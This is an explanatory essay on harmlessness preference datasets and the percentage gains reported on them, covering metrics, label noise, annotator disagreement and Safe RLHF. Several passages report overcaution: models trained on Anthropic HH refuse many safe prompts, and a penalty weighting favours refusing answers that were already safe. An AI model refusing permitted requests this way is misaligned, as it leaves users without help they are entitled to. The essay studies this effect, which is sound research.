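# What a percentage gain on a harmlessness preference dataset certifies

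## What is a harmlessness preference dataset, and what gains are reported on it?

A harmlessness preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two candidate responses and a label for the one that somebody judged less harmful. Developers use this data to train chat models to decline or answer safely when a user asks for help with harmful activities such as violence, fraud or abuse. Researchers also use it to compare training methods. A typical paper proposes a new method, applies it to one of a handful of public datasets, and reports that the trained model is more harmless than another model by some percentage. That percentage commonly refers to one of four quantities, and a model can show a large gain on one of them but a tiny gain on another.

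### One pair, and what training does with it

A harmlessness preference dataset contains tens or hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's verdict on which response is less harmful. People or models wrote many of the prompts to draw out bad answers. Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to mix into its food to keep it quiet. Response A names a human sleeping pill and a dose by body weight. Response B warns that the pill could kill the dog and suggests talking to the owner or filing a noise complaint. The annotator picks B as less harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) uses this format, with two model-generated responses and a crowdworker's label in each sample.

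The label is only a comparison. If response B had named a milder sedative, the annotator would probably still have picked it, and it would have entered the dataset as the preferred response. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) stress the difference between a harmless response and a merely less harmful one in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's dataset. Some datasets add a safety label, which marks a single response as safe or unsafe in absolute terms.

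Any training method that learns from preference pairs is a preference method, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then sample pairs of responses from it, have people label them, and train a second model, the reward model, to give any single response a score. The scores have to reproduce the labels, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

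P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when one response leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. This phase also penalizes large departures from the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

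Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They proved that the language model at the end of an ideal RLHF run already contains the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a response's reward equals β · log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability of the response under the trained model, p_ref its probability under the starting model, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty for straying. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the formula above turns into a loss on the language model itself:

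loss = −log sigmoid(β · log(p / p_ref) for the preferred response − β · log(p / p_ref) for the rejected one)

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety pairs in which the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is prohibited content. In the dog example, DPO makes a warning like B more likely, and a dosage like A less likely, than they were in the starting model.

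### The three datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Anthropic HH dataset, short for "helpful and harmless". For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers provoked a model in conversation and marked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The core set contains about 42,000 of these comparisons. In 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues counted over 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

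The BeaverTails dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, with 14 categories of harm. It also contains 361,903 comparisons with decoupled labels, meaning that annotators ranked the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later dataset from the same Peking University group. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled for safety, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Its 166,800 comparisons include separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as single overall preferences that weigh one against the other.

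Researchers rarely use such a dataset unmodified. For its DPO runs, for example, *HARC* (2026) kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF rows with exactly one safe and one unsafe response, drew 3,000 of them at random, and made the safe response the preferred one. This filter removes every pair in which the annotator had to choose between two unsafe responses or two safe ones. Two papers that both report training on PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore have used rather different data.

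### Four numbers

One recent paper contains all four of the usual quantities. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a variant of DPO for data with faulty labels. PORT gives less weight to the words in a pair that seem to result from a wrong label. To test it, they deliberately flipped a share of the training labels and compared PORT with plain DPO and eight other methods.

**Ranking accuracy** is the share of held-out preference pairs that a model orders as the annotator did. Random guessing scores 50%. It can be computed from a reward model's scores or from a DPO-trained model's implicit reward. Zhu and colleagues used it as a secondary check on 128 pairs from Anthropic HH. A reward model's ranking matched the dataset's label on 82.8% of the pairs that the untrained language model already distinguished clearly, but on only 59.4% of the pairs that it did not. A model can score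 well on this metric without writing good responses, because the metric only measures how it orders existing text.

To compute a **mean reward or cost score**, the researcher runs the trained model on a set of prompts, has a reward or cost model score each new response, and averages the scores. A cost model learns from harmlessness labels, and its higher scores mean more harm, with a score above zero meaning that the response is predicted to be unsafe. Good cost results are therefore negative, unless a paper flips the sign for readability. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, shows a cost of −4.71 as 4.71 in its figures.

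Percentages of a reward score are close to meaningless. Only differences between scores enter the Bradley-Terry formula, so one can add ten to every score without changing a single prediction, and the zero point is a matter of convention. Zhu and colleagues place it at the average score of the model before preference training. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset for general instruction-following, plain DPO then averages 2.66 and PORT 3.82, which looks like a 44% improvement. Had they put the zero ten points lower, the same two models would stand at 12.66 and 13.82, an improvement of 9%. (They report plain differences in score, which is the right thing to do.)

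**Win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually another language model, prefers one model's response to a baseline's. A win rate of 50% is parity, and the figure means little unless the baseline is known. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic HH, they had GPT-4 compare the model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset's test split. Zhu and colleagues compare with the SFT model. Ji and colleagues in effect do the same in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, where Alpaca2 reaches a harmlessness win rate of 94.0% over an earlier version of itself. A response wins if it is the less harmful of the two, so this figure does not mean that 94% of the model's responses are safe, and a weak baseline may be easy to beat.

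The rule for ties matters nearly as much. Zhu and colleagues show GPT-4 each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. They drop ties and contradictory verdicts from the denominator. If this procedure yielded 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties on 100 prompts, the win rate would be 67%. Counting each tie as half a win would make it 60%, and counting only outright wins over all prompts would make it 40%. They report win rates on Anthropic HH of 67.6% for PORT and 56.8% for DPO. They instruct GPT-4 to judge which response is better overall on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so even on the harmlessness half of the dataset, this is not strictly a harmlessness win rate.

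**Harmful-response rate** is the share of a model's responses to a stated set of prompts that a person or a classifier labels harmful. Many papers report its complement, the safety rate. Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from the Peking University data, generated one response per prompt with each model, and used a classifier to label the responses for safety. When 30% of the training labels had been flipped, the model trained with DPO gave 42 safe responses out of 100 and the model trained with PORT gave 55. Unlike a win rate, the harmful-response rate doesn't depend on a comparison model, and zero means that no response was labeled harmful. It is therefore the only one of the four measures that shows how often a model responds harmfully to the tested prompts.

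The same improvement can look large as a win rate and small as a mean cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares a small Llama model trained with an existing method, Safe RLHF, to one trained with the paper's own method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the harmlessness win rate over the SFT model was 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% for the new method. The mean costs were −2.97 and −3.03. That 0.06 lead corresponds to a preference of only 51.5% to 48.5% for the new method under the Bradley-Terry formula.

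In principle scores and win rates ought to agree. Bai and colleagues convert freely between them: a lead of one point on their reward model's scale amounts to 174 points on the Elo scale familiar from chess, or a win rate of 73%. That conversion relies on a scorer whose scores match the choices of the people who do the judging. In the experiment of Li and colleagues the scorer is a cost model and the judge is Gemini, and nothing forces the two to agree on what harm is or on how much of it is left. (A mean score also hides its spread, so the 51.5% is only a rough conversion.)

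### What "a 20% gain" can mean

The same improvement can be stated in different ways. For example, an old model might give harmful responses to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and a new model to 80 of the same prompts. For simplicity, we assume that the new model fixes 20 harmful responses and introduces no new ones, and that a judge declares a winner only when one response is harmful and the other is not. The other 980 prompts are ties.

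| Way of stating the change | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the harmful-response rate, in percentage points | 10% − 8% | 2 points |
| Relative fall in the harmful-response rate | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Relative rise in the safety rate | 2 / 90 | 2.2% |
| Win rate, ties left out | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Win rate, each tie as half a win | (20 + 490) / 1,000 | 51% |
| Win rate, ties as non-wins | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |

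Every figure in the last column is correct. "20% more harmless" is a fair paraphrase of the second row, but a reader who takes it to mean a drop of 20 percentage points, or a win rate of 70%, would be badly mistaken. A reader also can't calculate the harmful-response rate from a win rate. If the new model had made 60 harmful responses harmless and 40 harmless ones harmful, the harmful-response rate would still fall from 10% to 8%, but the win rate without ties would be 60% instead of 100%.

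A relative figure also doesn't show the starting rate. Falls from 10% to 8% and from 50% to 40% are both 20% reductions, but the first prevents 20 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts and the second prevents 100. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar and Smith, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the change in percentage points. Its method lowers harmful-response rates on prompts unlike the training data by 13.6 percentage points, averaged over three model families and three training runs with different random seeds. Readers who know the starting rate can then compute the relative change.

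PORT's result can be stated as several different percentage gains, so a figure without a unit is ambiguous. The rise in safe responses from 42 to 55 per 100 is a gain of 13 percentage points, a 31% relative rise in the safety rate, and a 22% relative fall in the harmful-response rate. The win rate over the SFT model is 10.8 points higher. A caption in the paper's appendix reports an improvement of 19.2% "compared with the SFT baseline", but it gives no formula, and the results below it include no row for the SFT model. PORT's win rate, averaged over the three levels of label noise, is 19.2% higher than DPO's. This may be a coincidence, but if the caption's figure was calculated this way, it is a ratio of two win rates and the comparison is with DPO.

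### Three levels of claim

Even when the arithmetic is clear and the unit is stated, we still need to know what the number is evidence for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most useful framework for this. It addresses attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. Applying the framework to harmlessness gains extends it only a little, because a harmful-response rate is also a share, in this case of prompts on which a judge flags the response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also expect their argument to hold for other kinds of evaluation.

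Their first example is a clinical trial in which researchers assign patients at random to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. Of the patients on the standard treatment, 40% survive, compared with 65% of those on the new one. The claim that 65 exceeds 40 is descriptive. It concerns only the patients in the trial and is indisputable. An inferential claim is about the wider population those patients came from, and it requires at least a statistical test. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative. It requires the inference, and three-year survival must also be a fair indicator of superiority, given that treatments have side effects and costs and that some patients cannot get them at all.

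The same ladder applies to PORT's safety rate:

- *Descriptive:* on these 100 prompts, with one response each, this classifier marked 55 of the PORT-trained model's responses safe and 42 of the DPO-trained model's.
- *Inferential:* on the wider population of prompts that the 100 represent, the PORT-trained model would also get more "safe" marks.
- *Evaluative:* the PORT-trained model is safer.

Papers tend to present evidence for the first claim but word their conclusions like the third, using evaluative phrases such as "more harmless." The first two claims would hold for a model that refused every request, but few people would call that model an improvement.

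Chouldechova and colleagues name two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing, however precisely they are measured. Three-year survival under one treatment, for example, shouldn't be compared with two-year survival under another. They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two ways to break a model's safety training, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method drew 392 responses per prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries alone. Win rates in harmlessness papers can have the same problem. One method's win rate may be measured against the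 preferred responses in Anthropic HH and another's against its own SFT model, so the method with the higher win rate is not necessarily the safer one.

The second condition is measurement validity, the extent to which the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. It can fail because of the prompts. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on adult dating apps, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the usage policies behind the set. It can also fail because of the judge, whose verdicts only approximate the researchers' intended definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues add that even a perfectly precise and flawlessly measured definition can be useless, such as one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

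Zhu and colleagues give an example of a PORT success that tests the definition. The prompt asks for a way to take one's sister for a walk by the river and push her in. The PORT-trained model replies with a long, cheerful ramble about Mother's Day, a drive in the country and ice cream at a winery, which they mark as harmless. The mark is defensible, since nothing in the reply would help anyone drown their sister. But the reply isn't a refusal, and a model that had lost the ability to follow a question would get the same mark.

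## What do the harmlessness labels record?

The meaning of a harmlessness label depends on the instructions the annotators received. Anthropic HH gave its annotators very little guidance on what harm is, while annotators for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF first went through a list of harm categories.

### Anthropic HH: the reply that the worker passed over

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a task titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". A worker wrote a message, read two replies and clicked the more harmful one, which became part of the conversation. The worker then wrote another message and repeated the process, making about four comparisons per conversation. The "preferred" response in the dataset is the one the worker did not choose.

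Every conversation continues from the worse reply, so the later comparisons come after the assistant has misbehaved. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could trick the models as thoroughly as possible. They concede that it is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advise others to continue from the better reply.

Bai and colleagues let the workers judge by intuition what counts as harmful, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement on labels. When they chose their regular workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, though a second group, who worked more occasionally, mainly did red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful replies). The labels therefore record what a fairly small group of mostly US-based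 contractors considered harmful.

The workers also indicated how strongly they preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a pair in which one reply is a little ruder counts as much as a pair in which one reply explains how to rob a bank.

To check the labels, the researchers judged about 320 comparisons themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which they call poor. The sample mixes helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so agreement on harmlessness alone could be higher or lower. They suspect the sample was unlucky, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. For comparison, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for preferences between summaries and 73% for general instruction-following.

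Careful workers can also get low agreement scores. When Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, they found that people who raised difficult topics scored lower because the choice between the two replies was harder.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF: harm categories first

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took the opening questions from red-teaming conversations and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, write several responses to each. More than 70 college-educated annotators then labeled the responses in two stages.

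In the first stage, an annotator checks one question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, self-harm, privacy violation and animal abuse. The annotator labels the answer "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotator judges the question and answer together, so a good answer to a bad question can still be labeled "safe". In the barking dog example, the warning about the sleeping pill would be labeled "safe" even though the user asked how to drug an animal.

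In the second stage, an annotator sees several responses to the same prompt with their safety labels attached, and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking has a fixed rule: every safe response ranks above every unsafe one. Annotators therefore exercise judgment only among responses with the same safety label. (If they think that a safety label is wrong, they can flag the response, and the research team then rechecks the comparisons that involve it.)

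In the large version of the dataset, each question-answer pair received 3.34 annotations on average, so Ji and colleagues could compute agreement rates. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons. Annotators evidently found it much easier to judge whether a response was safe than which of two responses was safer.

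PKU-SafeRLHF keeps this general scheme, but Ji and colleagues applied it by combining more than 28 human annotators with AI annotation. They report more consistent labels than in BeaverTails. That consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be among people working alone, because any annotators who rely on the same AI judgment will share its mistakes.

The list of harms grew to 19 categories, with additions such as copyright, cybercrime and human trafficking. Some overlap heavily: the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Each unsafe response also gets one of three severity levels:

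- *Minor:* brief, slight harm to individuals, who recover without outside help.
- *Moderate:* usually a breach of the law, with potentially severe harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, and a need for professional or government intervention.
- *Severe:* widespread and lasting harm, often to whole groups, that takes national or international resources to repair.

These severity levels could distinguish a model that has stopped insulting people from one that has stopped explaining how to poison a water supply, but the usual percentages don't reflect them. Even the formula Ji and colleagues use to train their cost model assigns +1 to every unsafe response, whatever its severity.

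### A preferred response can still be harmful

A comparison always has a winner, even when both responses are terrible. Chehbouni and colleagues checked by hand how often this happens in Anthropic HH. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then drew a random tenth of the 42,000 or so preferred conversations in the harmlessness data and sorted them:

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
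- In 44.5%, the assistant did no harm because it failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
- In 43.7%, the preferred response was itself harmful. It answered the provocation or insulted a minority group, and it won because the alternative was worse.

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, with one reading per conversation, so there is no agreement rate for the audit either. The categories also assume a real provocation, but some workers asked harmless questions, such as what one would write with alphabet soup. A normal, friendly answer to that fits none of the three groups, so 11.8% may understate the share of good responses. Even so, the 43.7% figure would have to be very wrong before "preferred" could be treated as "harmless".

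Models learn the failures in the data along with the refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an old model with no safety training, once on the helpfulness half of HH and once on the full dataset. The word "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of the first model's outputs and 20% of the second's, often in phrases about not having understood. On test prompts designed to expose needless refusals, the second model refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones.

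The topics may be part of the reason. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of HH than in the helpfulness half, so a model can learn to associate the words themselves with refusal. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, one model's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. The rate also fell for a second model, but not for a third.

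In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited the same dataset by counting how many of eight reward models, all ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, matched each human label. At most three models matched the label on 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs. All eight preferred the same response on about 30% of the harmlessness pairs, and their choice matched the human label in 74% of those cases, compared with 86% for helpfulness.

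Reward models can be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, half of them from the harmlessness data. These annotators could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original workers lacked. Where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, it was plainly wrong in 64% of cases. Where the reward models split, the annotators marked many harmlessness pairs "both are bad". Some of these pairs contained two workable ways to kill birds or cheat in an exam, and others contained two irrelevant replies. The 39% is a poor estimate of the share of wrong labels because many of those pairs have no right answer.

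Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that no reward model agreed with and deleted the harmlessness pairs whose labels matched one to three reward models. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the revised data to be better than or tied with one trained on the original data.

Pairs with two unsafe responses do more than add noise. DPO widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, so on such a pair it trains the model to favour one unsafe response over another, with no safe response to learn from. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.) They used a dataset of some 30,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, a sibling of BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, with a safety label on every response. If both responses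 were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They then ran DPO on three versions of the data:

| Pairs in the training data | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The first filter improved both the safety rate and helpfulness. The second raised the safety rate by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness below its starting level. The drop makes sense because the second filter removed the pairs with two safe responses, the only ones in which helpfulness decided the label. The remaining labels depended only on safety. The scores come from the Safe RLHF project's own evaluation models, which were not used in training but may rely on the same definition of harm as the dataset.

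The safety rate rose by 24 points between the first row and the last, with no change to the training method. Researchers comparing a new method with DPO therefore have to train both on the same pairs. Otherwise, a filter like the one in *HARC*, which kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, could produce a large gain by itself.

### The noise ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any model can match their labels. To estimate the limit, suppose that every pair has a true answer, and that each annotator gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

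agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

For the harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails, agreement is 0.6091. Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.6091 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.27

A model that always knew the true answer would match a label whenever the annotator was right, which is 1 − e, or about 73% of the time. The same calculation can be done for the other agreement rates:

| Labels | Agreement | Implied error rate | Ceiling for a perfect model |
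|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 10% | 90% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness comparisons | 62.39% | 25% | 75% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness comparisons | 60.91% | 27% | 73% |
| Anthropic HH, helpfulness and harmlessness together | 63% | 25% | 75% |

The last row assumes that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers are wrong equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong on 37% of the pairs, and the ceiling would be 63%.

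The 73% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly over all pairs. If annotators instead never erred on 22% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 78%, they would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 61% overall. A perfect model would match the labels at the same rate, so its ceiling would also be 61%. An agreement rate of 60.91% is compatible with any ceiling between 61% and 73%, provided that errors are independent and that annotators are right at least half the time on every pair.

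In BeaverTails, disagreement between annotators is probably spread unevenly across the pairs. When annotators work from the same safety labels, the ranking rule settles every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so they can disagree only on the other pairs. If such mixed pairs made up just 22% of the comparisons, the annotators would agree on the rest only as often as by chance.

Collecting more labels per pair removes only some of the error. If errors are independent and evenly spread at 27%, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong about 18% of the time, and the accuracy ceiling rises to 82%. More labels don't help on pairs where annotators effectively choose at random, because the majority vote is then random too.

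A model can also exceed the ceiling if the annotators share the same mistakes. For example, if most of them prefer a polite response to a blunt one regardless of content, a model can learn that preference and match their labels better than a model that always picked the less harmful response. An accuracy well above 73% on single harmlessness labels from BeaverTails would therefore need an explanation before it could count as a good result.

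Random label errors matter less for training than these figures suggest. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, including HH and an edition of PKU-SafeRLHF, and the reward models trained on them kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%, but they still usually ranked the right response first. Random flips push in both directions, so they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs.

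Shen and colleagues also found that predictions from models trained on HH collapsed towards 50% faster than those from two of the other datasets, and they suggest that HH may have been noisier to begin with. The arithmetic fits this. Flipping 30% of perfect labels leaves 30% wrong, but flipping 30% of labels that are already wrong 27% of the time leaves 41% wrong, which is not far from useless. The evidence is only suggestive, however. With Llama 2 7B as the base model, HH suffered most from the flips, while with the chat version of the same model it suffered no more than the others. (The makers of that version had already trained it on part of HH.)

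### Is there a true answer?

The calculation of error rates assumes that each pair has a true answer, and methods that clean up noisy labels often assume the same. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) state that every comparison has a true preference that nobody observes. Their method starts with a guess at the true preferences, uses it to estimate how reliable each annotator is, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats. Training then gives less weight to a pair with a 3-to-2 vote than to one with a 5-to-0 vote. They add that the "true preference" is a statistical summary of conflicting judgments and needn't be the one objectively correct answer. An annotator counted as wrong for disagreeing with that summary may therefore just have a different view of harm.

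One way to test the assumption is to ask the same person twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 720 pairs from Anthropic HH, half of them from the harmlessness data. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, labelled the same pairs in two formats at different times. In one, they chose between the two responses or declared no preference. In the other, they rated each response from 1 to 5. Two different people chose the same option on 59% of the pairs. A person's choice matched the order implied by their own ratings on only 60%.

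Across the two formats, annotators agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and annotators reversed their preference on only about 12% of the pairs. They were also judging overall quality, not harm specifically. Still, if each annotator had a settled opinion about every pair and the disagreement came from differences between people, annotators should have agreed with themselves much more often. The pairs that divided annotators in one format were also mostly different from those that divided them in the other, so the pairs alone don't explain the disagreement.

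*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels express no preference. It draws on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question again months later. He called such answers non-attitudes. Other answers express a real preference, but one formed on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Two people can also each answer consistently but mean different things by "harmful", and repeating the question would not reveal this.

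HH, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are poorly suited to such a test, because the same person seldom rates the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two other datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points for 20% of the near-identical items that the same person had rated twice. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is a clear example of a non-attitude, but it provides little evidence about harm ratings, because people have little reason to care how a chatbot greets them.

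PluriHarms is more relevant, because its annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a rewording of the same request. There were 281 cases in which a person rated two prompts with the same meaning. The two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of these cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. Most of the judgments were therefore fairly stable, which counts against the idea that people have no real views on harm. But a difference of 15 points could easily decide which of two similar responses wins a comparison, and BeaverTails annotators have to make close comparisons whenever two responses share a safety label.

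The noise ceiling applies even if there is no true answer, because e can instead be the probability that an annotator gives the less popular answer. A perfect model then always predicts the more popular answer, and it still can't match more than about 73% of single labels. Its success would mean that it has learned what a particular group of annotators tends to say, since there is no further fact about the pair for it to get right.

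The assumption that annotators' errors are independent is harder to defend. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern is real, though, the errors tend towards leniency and don't cancel out. A model that perfectly reproduced the average annotator's ratings would then be too permissive by the standards of the more consistent annotators, and this would not show in the agreement rate.

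## Does separating harmlessness from helpfulness isolate safety?

Annotators for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF gave separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single verdict forces them to weigh one against the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-structured answer. Annotators asked to pick the better response must decide whether "better" means more useful or less dangerous. With separate labels, they can mark the full answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful.

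The harmlessness label may not measure only safety, even when it is separate from helpfulness. The less harmful response in this example also does nothing for the user, so a model trained on it could learn to prefer less harmful responses or to prefer unhelpful ones.

### How Safe RLHF works

The method turns one collection of response pairs into two datasets. In the helpfulness dataset, the label marks the response that better addresses the prompt. In the harmlessness dataset, it marks the *more harmful* response, and each response also has a safety label s, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.

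The reward model learns from the helpfulness labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model's loss has two extra terms:

loss = −log sigmoid(C₁ − C₂) − log sigmoid(s₁ · C₁) − log sigmoid(s₂ · C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ the cost of the less harmful one. The first term only pushes the two costs apart, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The terms with s fix the zero point. If an annotator labelled a response harmful, a cost of +2 adds a penalty of 0.13, while −2 adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero.

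A meaningful zero makes it possible to set a limit. Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of every single response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximize mean reward, subject to mean cost + d ≤ 0

The constant d is a safety margin. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which required a mean cost of −3 or lower. To enforce the limit, they train the model on a combined score:

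mean reward − λ · (mean cost + d)

The multiplier λ sets the price of harm, and it changes during training:

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α · λ (old) · (mean cost + d)

With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, λ rises by about 4% per step when the mean cost is one point above the limit and falls by about 4% when it is one point below. The penalty for harm therefore grows while the model produces too much of it, and training can focus on helpfulness when the model is well within the limit.

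The value of λ can determine whether a model refuses. Suppose a slightly sensitive question could get either a curt refusal with a reward of −1 and a cost of −8, or a careful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. Both costs are below zero, so both responses count as safe. At λ = 1 the refusal scores 7 and the answer 4 (omitting d, which is the same for both). At λ = 0.1 the refusal scores −0.2 and the answer 2.2. The scores are equal at λ = 0.5, and above that training favours the refusal, even though the answer was already safe.

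Averaging also allows the opposite failure. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have a mean of −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is plainly harmful.

### The results from 2023

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with no particular safety training, through three rounds of Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. That is a fall of 51 percentage points, or 95% in relative terms.

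The evaluation prompts came from three sources: prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. In these phases, which came before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training mix. Some test prompts therefore came from the same people and sessions as some training prompts. These red-team prompts were written to break Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, not Beaver-v3, so the 2.45% doesn't estimate how Beaver-v3 would have held up against a fresh attack.

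To test the value of decoupling, the researchers had the first round's responses relabelled with a single overall preference and trained a model on those labels with PPO. The model became notably more helpful than Alpaca, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison changes both the labels and the training objective, so it can't show how much the labels contributed.

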